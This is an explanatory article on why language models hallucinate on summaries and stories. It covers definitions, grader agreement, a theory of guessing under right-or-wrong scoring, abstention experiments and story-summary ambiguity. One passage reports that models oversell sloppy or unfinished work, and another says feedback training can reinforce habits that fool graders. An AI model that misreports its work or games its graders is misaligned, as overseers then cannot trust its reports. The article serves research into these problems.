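# Why Language Models Hallucinate on Tasks Without a Clear Right Answer, Such as Summaries and Stories

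## What hallucination means when there is no answer key

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one fragment after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers say a model hallucinates when it presents an unsupported claim as if it had support. The best-known cases are wrong answers to factual questions, such as a court ruling that no court ever made, and readers can check these against a reference work. But people also ask models to summarise reports and write stories. No reference work lists the right output for these tasks, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence is a mistake.

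An invented news item is enough to show how the disagreement arises.

> The public library in Harwick closed on Monday after a pipe burst above the reading room. Staff moved 4,000 books to the town hall. The council expects repairs to take six weeks.

Suppose a model's summary of it contains these sentences:

- Harwick's library shut on Monday after a burst pipe.
- Water damaged the reading room.
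- The council has set aside £200,000 for the repairs.

Each sentence makes one claim, meaning one statement a reader can check. The sentence about the closure is a paraphrase, and the £200,000 is an invention. The water damage is a plausible inference, since the pipe was above the room, staff carried the books out, and repairs will take weeks. But the item contains nothing about water reaching the reading room, so this is a grey-zone claim, which careful readers can defensibly label either supported or unsupported.

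Such claims can be tested for faithfulness and for factuality. A claim is faithful if it is supported by the source text it purports to report, and factual if it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. If the reporter got the day wrong and the library really closed on Tuesday, the paraphrase is faithful but false. If the council did approve the £200,000 but the model took the figure from another article, the sentence is true but unfaithful.

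A hallucination is content that a model presents as supported when neither its source nor the facts support it. By that definition, the £200,000 is a hallucination only if the money does not exist. Stories need a different definition because there are no outside facts about an imaginary lighthouse keeper. In a story, a hallucination is a detail that contradicts what the story or the request has established, as when the keeper's dead brother telephones in chapter six and no character reacts.

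Definitions of hallucination differ. *HALoGEN* (2025), a collection of tests for hallucination, counts anything in a summary that does not follow from the given text, even if it is correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for confident but false answers. If a summary mentioned a real £200,000 grant that was not in the given text, that would be a hallucination under *HALoGEN*'s definition but not under OpenAI's.

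### Contradicting a source and adding to it

An older distinction, from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues' *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), is between intrinsic hallucinations, which garble material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside it. When summarizing an article about the London mayoral race, one model produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office, but nothing in it confirms that he had held it. Another model gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is extrinsic. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document did not count as hallucinations.

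The terms have since shifted a little. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) defines intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Its example of a contradiction is a summary that gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved when the source gives 2019. Under these definitions, the phrase about Khan would arguably become extrinsic, since the article does not rule it out.

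A summary can add information that is missing from its source without being wrong. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with summaries by four models and the one-sentence introduction that the journalist had written. In 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, all three annotators marked at least one word as hallucinated. These sentences often contained true information that the rest of the article did not repeat, so counting every addition as an error would be a mistake. Maynez and colleagues argued for accepting additions that are true and improve the summary. This would have excused few of the additions made by the 2020 models, because over 90% of them were false.

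The tolerance for additions also varies with the task. Ji and colleagues give the standard definition of hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but the source depends on the task. For a summary it is the document, for a program that writes up sports statistics it is the table of figures, and for a chatbot it is the conversation so far, sometimes with reference material. They report that tolerance for invention is very low in summaries and data reports and higher in open conversation, where developers also want the chatbot to be engaging. Most of the translation literature they reviewed uses "hallucination" only for output that has no connection to the original.

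Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, sort hallucinations by whether the output conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established facts. In their example of a model contradicting its earlier text, an answer about the commissioner of the NBA starts with Adam Silver and ends with his predecessor, Stern. Self-contradiction is the category that matters most for fiction. They also count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard workable, though they concede that many researchers disagree. Some unverifiable content, such as an idea for a research paper, need not be a mistake.

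*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to define the term consistently. In its opening example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on factual questions might not, because it is true. The paper proposes that anyone who measures hallucination should specify three things: a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim can then be classed as true, false or unknown, and an output hallucinates if and only if at least one of its claims is false.

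In the library example, this approach works well for the paraphrase and less well for everything else. If the rules treat the news item as a complete account of events, as they do in Liu and colleagues' summary example, the unmentioned £200,000 is arguably false. If the rules don't call the account complete, the figure is unknown, and so not a hallucination. The water damage is disputed under either rule, because someone still has to decide how much a burst pipe above a room implies. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary is not. Choosing a definition removes ambiguity but can leave vagueness, as with the water damage.

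### What makes a task fuzzy

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A task is crisp if success can be verified and experts reliably agree. Tasks are fuzzier when it is hard to specify what makes an output good and reasonable experts may disagree. Arithmetic, summaries and stories fall at different points on this spectrum.

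| | Arithmetic | Summary | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | What is 17 × 24? | Summarise the library item | Write a story set in a flooded library |
| Acceptable outputs | One, 408 | Many | No practical limit |
| What fixes correctness | The rules of multiplication | The source, plus a judgement about what follows from it | The request, plus whatever the story has established |
| Is invention wanted? | No | Usually not | Yes |

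A fuzzy task has many acceptable outputs and no answer key, so quality and even correctness are matters of judgement. Having many acceptable outputs is not enough to make a task fuzzy. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers, but you can check any answer against a list. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses that example for a class of tasks with several verifiable answers, and puts creative writing and advice among those with none.

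*Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons a task can be fuzzy. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but success is hard to check. A request for "a good story" has the first problem. A faithful summary of a 900-page inquiry report mostly has the second, since checking it means reading the report.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to grade. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, though nobody can write down exactly how. Fuzzy tasks also have parts with clear right answers. If the summary says the library closes on Friday, that claim is either right or wrong.

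### Who grades the output

Without an answer key, human graders read an output and label its claims, score it, or pick the better of two versions. Researchers often give the same item to several people because one reader's label on a borderline claim is weak evidence.

An automatic judge is a model that labels or scores outputs, or chooses between them, typically by applying a written rubric. It is much cheaper than a human judge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* lists proposed uses beyond testing other models, including marking student assignments, reviewing scientific papers and assessing job applications.

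A critic is a model that writes a critique, which is a description of what is wrong with an output. A judge might give the library summary six out of ten, while a critic might write that the news item contains no figure for the cost of repairs, which a reader can check in seconds. The critic might also report a flaw that is not there.

In training from human feedback, developers show graders pairs of outputs, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict those preferences as a score. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher, which can also reinforce habits that fool the graders.

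### How much graders agree

When no key exists, researchers usually report agreement: how often independent graders give the same label. The raw percentage can flatter the graders. If nearly every sentence in a batch is fine, two people who wave almost everything through will agree most of the time without having examined much. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for two graders, subtracts the agreement to expect from chance:

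kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here are two invented batches of 100 summary sentences. In each, the ten disagreements split evenly between the graders.

| | Batch with few flagged sentences | Batch with many flagged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders: supported | 85 | 45 |
| Both graders: unsupported | 5 | 45 |
| Graders differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
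| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the batch with few flagged sentences, each grader accepts 90 out of 100. Two people labelling at random at that rate would both accept 81% of the sentences and both reject 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. The graders actually agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The low figure reflects real disagreement, since both graders flagged only five of the 15 sentences that at least one of them flagged.

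The same gap turns up in practice. Jain and colleagues asked people whether two model answers to a request were meaningfully different. Raw agreement was 90%, while Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.67. Raw agreement ran from 0.99 on questions with a single right answer down to 0.74 on creative writing. (These people were comparing answers, not looking for errors, so the figures say only indirectly how well graders would agree on hallucinations.)

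In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had three trained annotators label hallucinations in real chatbot conversations. Their agreement was 0.591 on a version of kappa for more than two graders, which by convention is moderate. Maynez and colleagues' annotators reached 0.67 to 0.73 when they sorted words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic, and 0.88 to 0.91 when they judged whether the hallucinated summaries were true, which they could check using Wikipedia and Google. These figures measure only how closely the graders agreed, and graders who share a blind spot can agree and still be wrong.

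### Three readings of one claim

Many people suspect that models hallucinate more where correctness is unclear. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, write that hallucination appears mainly in open-ended text tasks, and less often where a model picks from fixed options. The format partly explains this contrast, since a model choosing between "positive" and "negative" can be wrong but cannot make anything up. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly reports from experience that models oversell sloppy or unfinished work, mostly on tasks that are larger, harder or not easy to check with a program.

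The suspicion could mean that models make more errors on tasks without a clear right answer. It could also mean that they make no more errors, but graders catch fewer of them. Or it could mean that more sentences are open to dispute, so the number of hallucinations counted depends on the grader.

These are easy to confuse, as a made-up example illustrates. A grader checks 100 sums and catches all 10 that are wrong. The same grader checks 100 summary sentences and catches 6 of the 10 that are plainly wrong. Another 20 are grey-zone claims like the water damage, and the grader marks half of them unsupported. The reported hallucination rate is 10% for the sums and 16% for the summary, even though the model made 10 plain errors in each.

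Real comparisons are also hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 31.4% of chatbot answers overall and in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers, which seems to contradict the suspicion. But the conversations date from 2023, so the rates are for old models. More importantly, the team had removed clusters of requests for stories and code because such content is hard to evaluate objectively. *HALoGEN* also leaves out creative and subjective writing, so both datasets are missing many of the tasks that have no clear right answer.

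*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) compares closed questions with open-ended reports, using agents, which are programs that search the web and write up what they find. The agents fabricated more often on the closed questions. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of those questions, which demand one exact item, whereas in a report an agent can cover a gap in its findings with broad material. Such a report may contain fewer errors because the agent never has to name what it failed to find, but it may also just make the failure harder to see.

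Language models hallucinate even when a question has a definite answer. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models in artificial settings, such as chess, where software can check whether each claim is true. The best models made almost no mistakes about what was directly in view, but hallucinated when they had to remember earlier observations or predict the result of an action.

The argument that graders catch fewer hallucinations on open-ended tasks rests partly on the graders' expertise. In the law article *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) contrasts legal questions that have one possible answer with open-ended ones. Mik argues that whether an open-ended answer contains a hallucination at all depends on the reader's expertise and opinion, and that less competent readers will find fewer. Mik does not measure this effect. To do so, a researcher would need tasks of equal difficulty, experts to recheck what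 ordinary graders had passed, and a separate count of grey-zone claims.

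## How next-word training and right-or-wrong scoring produce guesses

If models do make more errors on tasks without a clear right answer, the cause should lie in how developers train and test them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that reworks a 2025 OpenAI preprint, gives the most developed theory of why models make things up at all. The first part of the theory is a theorem about pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The second part is about the tests developers later use to compare models, most of which score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. Both parts fit short factual questions much better than summaries or stories.

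### Why a model trained on true text still makes errors

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training text. Kalai and colleagues ask whether errors would remain even if every training text were true.

The plausible answers to a prompt fall into two sets, valid answers (V) and errors (E). An answer with even one falsehood goes into E, and "I don't know" goes into V. The pretrained model gives each answer a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the answers in E.

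Now consider an easier job. Someone hands you a shuffled pile of answers, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random picks from E, and you label each one valid or not. Any language model can do this if you label an answer valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain cut-off probability. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that this rate puts a floor under the other:

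err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V|/min|E| − δ

- max|V| is the number of valid answers to whichever prompt has the most of them.
- min|E| is the number of erroneous answers to whichever prompt has the fewest. The cut-off probability is 1/min|E|.
- δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cut-off and the share of training answers that lie above it.

Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave those answers too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training would make that adjustment. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated in roughly this sense if the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains.

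The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error more than the cut-off probability, which is at least twice the error's share of the pile. If it rejects a valid answer, the model gives little probability to an answer that real text contains. When δ is small, the model still puts about as much probability below the cut-off as the training text does, so the missing probability must go to other unlikely answers. If valid answers are scarce, they can account for only a little of it, and the rest goes to errors. The fraction max|V|/min|E| allows for the part that valid answers can account for.

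All this applies to pretrained models. Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, can make δ large, and the bound then guarantees little. In a talk on the OpenAI preprint, a co-author said post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The preprint describes a program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

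### Birthdays, and facts seen once

Suppose the prompts ask for people's birthdays, as a day and month. For each person 364 dates are wrong, so |E| = 364. The right date and "I don't know" are both valid, so |V| = 2. If the classifier mislabels 20% of the pile and δ is 0.01, then

err ≥ 2 × 0.2 − 2/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.38

and at least 38% of the model's answers are wrong. The 20% is roughly what to expect if 40% of the questions concern birthdays that never appeared in the training text. On those the classifier can do no better than chance, so it mislabels about half.

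Nobody can count the facts a training text left out, but there is an old way to estimate how many there are. Alan Turing's estimator takes the share of observations seen exactly once as the chance that the next observation will be new. A birdwatcher whose list is full of species seen only once should expect more new ones. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that with at least 99% probability

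err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. That holds only when the number of training examples is very large, because the paper's formula subtracts a term that shrinks as the number grows. With a million examples that term is still about 0.12, so the guaranteed minimum is nearer 8%.

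A model could perfectly memorise facts that appear only once in its training data. These facts matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the data altogether. Nothing in training depends on the answers to questions about the missing facts. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore treats those answers as if they were drawn at random after training, which means no model can do well at predicting them.

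### When most of the answers are fine

Kalai and colleagues don't apply their theorem to stories, so what follows is an inference from the formula and not a result of theirs. Say the prompt asks for a story set in a flooded library, and valid stories are half as numerous as stories with an error in them. With the other numbers unchanged,

err ≥ 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.01 = −0.11

For stories, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is below zero, so it gives no information, though the model might still write terrible stories. If the classifier does no worse than a coin toss, its error rate, err_iiv, is at most 0.5, and the bound is uninformative whenever there are at least as many valid answers as errors. Because the formula uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E| across all prompts, adding one story request to a list of birthday questions would also make the bound uninformative for the whole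 list.

The one-half is an assumption, though, and is probably far too high for a long story. In a ten-sentence story, each sentence might have as many faulty versions as sound ones, and one faulty sentence might make the whole story an error. There would then be 1,023 faulty stories for every sound one, and the fraction would fall from one-half to about 0.001.

The bound is still weak because it depends on how well the classifier spots random faulty stories, which is easy and tells us little about how often a model makes a single error in an otherwise good story. If the model gets each sentence wrong 5% of the time, independently, and otherwise spreads its probability evenly, about 40% of its stories contain an error, but the formula's lower bound is only 4%. Faulty stories picked at random have about five faulty sentences each, so the classifier rejects nearly all of them and err_iiv is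 under 3%.

Other theorists have studied tasks with many valid outputs more directly. The OpenAI preprint cites work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text will either produce invalid outputs or be unable to produce some valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that the trade-off can be worse. For any hallucination rate above zero, there is a collection of languages on which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, even if it produces only a narrow range of outputs.

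*Innovation* (2026) criticises the 2024 bound by Kalai and Vempala, which the *Nature* theorem builds on, because under some assumptions the bound becomes uninformative as the training text grows. It instead proves that a model which gives probability to statements it never saw must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however much text it trained on. This result seems to fit fiction better, since novelty is the aim there. But all these proofs need a fixed set of valid outputs, and two readers of a story may disagree about which outputs are valid.

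### What carries over to summaries

The singleton result assumes that the right answer is arbitrary and that the model can learn it only from training. In a summary, the answer is in the prompt. If the news item in the prompt gives Monday as the day of the Harwick library's closure, it hardly matters whether the closure appeared in the training text once or never.

Even for facts, rarity isn't the only cause of hallucination. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly, so few of them should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be a poor way to store such information.

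Their other explanation, that the model itself is badly suited to the task, applies better to summaries. Their example is a trigram model, a type of program from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". At the gap, it uses only the words "out of", so the pronoun can't affect its prediction. If the two prompts are equally common, it must get at least half of them wrong, even though each prompt contains the information needed to complete it correctly.

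Newer models have milder versions of this problem. In 2025 OpenAI asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out its reasoning first, correctly answered 1. A summary that calls a candidate for mayor a former mayor looks like the same kind of failure, since the model has the information it needs but combines it wrongly. An added detail like the £200,000 for repairs needs a different explanation. Perhaps news items about damaged buildings often mention a cost, and a model trained to write plausible continuations adds one.

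That is a conjecture, because Kalai and colleagues tested no summaries. They acknowledge that hallucination is hard to define and measure in answers containing several vague claims, and they avoid the problem by treating the set of errors, E, as abstract. They count any biography containing a falsehood as an error, though they concede that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) follows that suggestion and proposes scoring each text on a scale under several standards at once. The theorem can't be applied to the sentence about water damage at Harwick until someone decides whether it belongs in E or in V, the set of valid outputs.

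### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

Post-training reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think it would fall further if the standard tests didn't reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is more than the zero points for "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.

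They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, even though it is wrong more than three times as often. When the prompt told both models to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 21.8% to 20.2%. It had scored lower in the first comparison because it declined to guess. Developers use scores like these to choose data, methods and models, so rewarding guesses can shape a model even if nobody trains it on the test itself.

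Of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. WildBench is also the closest of the ten to a task without a clear right answer, but it may still favour bluffing. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer that contains factual errors or hallucinations, or omits key information, gets 5 or 6. A summary that leaves out an important detail therefore falls in the same band as one that invents a detail, so the scoring gives little incentive to leave out an uncertain one.

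Another of the ten, IFEval, includes a prompt that asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page in more than 300 words, without commas. The score depends on whether the answer follows the instructions, so an invented detail doesn't lower it.

The usual remedy is to take points off for errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. That is above zero only when

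p > L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Awarding t points for "I don't know" and nothing for errors has the same effect. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the incentive created by such a rule doesn't help a model that can't estimate its own chance of being right.

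### Telling the model what an error costs

Graders usually apply penalties for wrong answers without stating them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the prompt, much as exams with negative marking tell students about it in advance. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when they carry a large penalty. The researchers would like popular tests to adopt such rules because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about.

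Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple fix for hallucination. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. The researchers ran four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without this check. Each cell below shows the score without the check and then with it.

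| | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

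Under ordinary scoring, the check reduces errors but also lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about leaderboard rank would leave it out. The check raises every model's score when the scoring rule is stated.

The table favours open rubrics a bit less than it seems to. The second column of scores shows that the check is worthwhile even when the models aren't told about the penalty. When the rule was stated but there was no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so Kalai and colleagues changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore come from a different procedure. Stating the rule helped most clearly at a penalty of 1, where three of the four models did much better even without the check. Grok 4, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored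 below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

### Whether models respond to the penalty

An open rubric works only if models adjust to the threshold or penalty it states. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but other tests had worse results. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points on questions from school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result. As the penalty grew, the models' stated confidence held steady, as it should, but they kept answering, and their average scores on hard questions fell well below zero.

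*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests the proposal most directly, using the *Nature* paper's wording on small open models. With a 75% threshold, the 12 main model versions abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line, and also lowered it slightly without the line. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain, not to the penalty for errors.

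Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise, but it also barely rose in other models that started much lower. Moon's models have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, making them much smaller than frontier models, so this doesn't refute the *Nature* result. Still, it means that a rise in abstention is weak evidence that a model is weighing the stakes.

Models do seem to have some usable sense of their own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, even though the prompt set no threshold. It abstained more when the instructions set a higher one. Moon instead used software to estimate the chance that an answer was right and withhold it if the estimate fell below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this worked clearly better than asking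 the model to decide. But the advantage could disappear when Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another.

Training a model to abstain works better than asking it to. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 for errors, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. It learned to abstain on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on everything. Both this training and Moon's calibration depend on questions with known answers, which fuzzy tasks lack.

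### Pricing an error in a summary

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the true value of a response is subjective and depends on context. Making up what an acronym stands for usually does less harm than making up the capacity of a lift. A stated penalty determines how the test scores an error, but it doesn't measure how bad the error is. Users rarely include a penalty in their requests, so stating one also makes the test less like ordinary use. A scheme that allows only right, wrong and "I don't know" has no category for hedges such as "I would guess". In a summary, the natural way to abstain is to leave out the doubtful detail or say that the source doesn't mention it.

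Graders can still score a summary claim by claim. Suppose a supported claim earns one point, an unsupported one loses three, and half of all graders would accept the sentence about water damage in the reading room. Including the sentence earns 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, so a model trained on this score should learn to leave it out. With no penalty, including it earns 0.5 on average, so the model should learn to put it in. In both cases, p is now the chance that a grader will accept the claim, which can be well above the chance that the source supports it if graders miss errors.

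## Where a paraphrase or inference becomes an error in a summary

If half of all graders accept the sentence about water damage in the Harwick reading room and half reject it, neither group is necessarily careless, because either label is defensible. Graders who can choose only "supported" or "unsupported" have to record this difference of opinion as a judgment about the summary.

Ambiguous grammar alone can also make it unclear whether a summary is wrong. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, discuss a summary in which Angela Merkel says Europe can no longer depend completely on others after "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". If the phrase means that Trump commented on both subjects, the summary is wrong, because the article doesn't report that. If it means that Merkel was responding to Trump's comments on climate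 change and, separately, to Brexit, the summary is right.

Koupaee and colleagues call a summary sentence ambiguous only if it has more than one correct reading in light of the source and those readings lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness.

### Four sources of disagreement in story summaries

Summaries of stories are especially likely to contain such sentences because fiction writers leave things unsaid on purpose. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story about an abduction, which a model's summary attributed to aliens. Many readers find that reasonable, but others correctly object that the story mentions only strange figures. The paper's title refers to the film *Inception*, which ends before viewers can see whether a spinning top falls over. A summary that says the top is about to fall adds an interpretation that the film doesn't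 confirm.

The abduction story comes from StorySumm, a dataset that Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) built from 32 amateur stories on Reddit. Most are under a page long, and obscure enough that models are unlikely to have trained on summaries of them. Three models from the GPT and Claude series summarised each story, which gave 96 summaries with 568 sentences in total. The team dropped any story that its members found too ambiguous to agree on, so the dataset probably understates how often readers of fiction disagree.

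For the 2025 paper, two of the researchers went through the annotators' disagreements and sorted the causes into four types:

- **Wording.** The summary uses a word that overlaps in meaning with the story's word but also allows other interpretations.
- **Detail.** The summary assumes something minor that the story never mentions.
- **Causation.** The summary skips part of how an event came about.
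- **Explicit.** The summary states outright what the story only implies or deliberately leaves open, as with the aliens.

A story that the researchers wrote into one of their prompts illustrates the first three. Shelly's dog almost eats an injured squirrel. She takes the squirrel home in her pocket, gets a vet's advice on nursing it, and releases it within a couple of weeks. The prompt presents five summary sentences and marks four as not objective. It doesn't sort the four by type, but they fit the list well. "The dog's prey drive is activated" is a matter of wording. The "little fluffy squirrel" adds a detail, since the story never describes it. "She figures out how to nurse it back to health" leaves out the vet.

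This standard is strict, and most people would probably accept all of those sentences. Subbiah and colleagues found that wording was the most common problem in the models' summaries and the explicit type was the rarest, so most of the ambiguity was accidental. They regard the first three types as always undesirable, but the explicit type can be acceptable if the summary is meant to interpret the story as well as condense it.

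An assumed detail is hard to distinguish from a plain error. In another StorySumm example, a summary describes a beam of light abducting a man "from his car while drinking a soda". The story mentions the taste of a gas station coke before the light pulled the narrator into the sky, but it never mentions a car. Every annotator marked the car as an error. Yet a drink from a gas station suggests a car about as strongly as a beam of light and strange figures suggest aliens, and the main difference between the two cases is that the annotators agreed about the car.

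The two problems also overlap in the labels, because most of the sentences that StorySumm's annotators called unfaithful were ones the researchers later called subjective.

### How often readers split

Subbiah and colleagues had three freelance annotators judge each claim, and all three gave the same label to 73% of the claims written by models. To find out whether the disagreement over the rest was due to the claims being written by models, the researchers asked three graduate students in computer science to summarise 15 of the stories. The annotators also disagreed about some of the students' claims. They were unanimous on 76% of the 108 claims, which was not a statistically significant difference from the models' 73%.

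Some of these disagreements come from annotators' mistakes rather than real ambiguity. For a cleaner test, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet take claims from StorySumm and either add one of the four ambiguities or remove it. The annotators agreed unanimously on 56% of the versions meant to be clear and 27% of those meant to be unclear. Three people guessing at random between two labels would agree unanimously 25% of the time, so agreement on the unclear claims was only slightly above chance.

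The ambiguities on the list therefore cause disagreement. But 56% is low for claims that are supposed to be clear, and well below the 73% for ordinary model-written claims. The researchers attributed much of the remaining disagreement to annotator error.

### Rewriting a claim instead of labelling it

Subbiah and colleagues propose having a model repair a claim to measure how far it is from being safe, which a label can't show. The model reads the story, the summary and one sentence from the summary. If the sentence contains something subjective or unfaithful, the model makes the smallest edit that fixes it. Otherwise, it repeats the sentence unchanged. For example, the model changes the claim about aliens to match the story's description of the abduction.

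The researchers call this the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric. Its simplest output is whether the sentence changed at all. They can also count the words that changed, or have the model explain its edits and count the separate problems it lists. The corrected sentence and the reason for the correction are more useful to a reader than any of these numbers.

To test the method, the researchers showed annotators either the original or the new version of claims that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had chosen to rewrite.

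| | Original claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators gave the same label | 36% | 57% |
| At least two of the three called it faithful | 20% | 89% |
| Annotators preferred this version | 23% | 77% |

The starting figure of 36% is so much lower than the earlier 73% because the model had picked out the troublesome claims. Most annotators had rejected four-fifths of these claims before any rewriting, so in many cases the model was probably correcting a plain error rather than clarifying a debatable claim. The rise in agreement doesn't separate the effect of corrections from that of clarifications. After rewriting, annotators still disagreed on 43% of the claims.

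The metric also depends heavily on the rewriting model. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4 rewrote 203, 390 or 486 of the 568 sentences, while Claude rewrote between 218 and 341 and typically changed at least twice as much of each sentence. A developer who compares two summarisers this way has to keep the rewriting model and the prompt fixed, and even then the score partly measures how much that model tends to edit.

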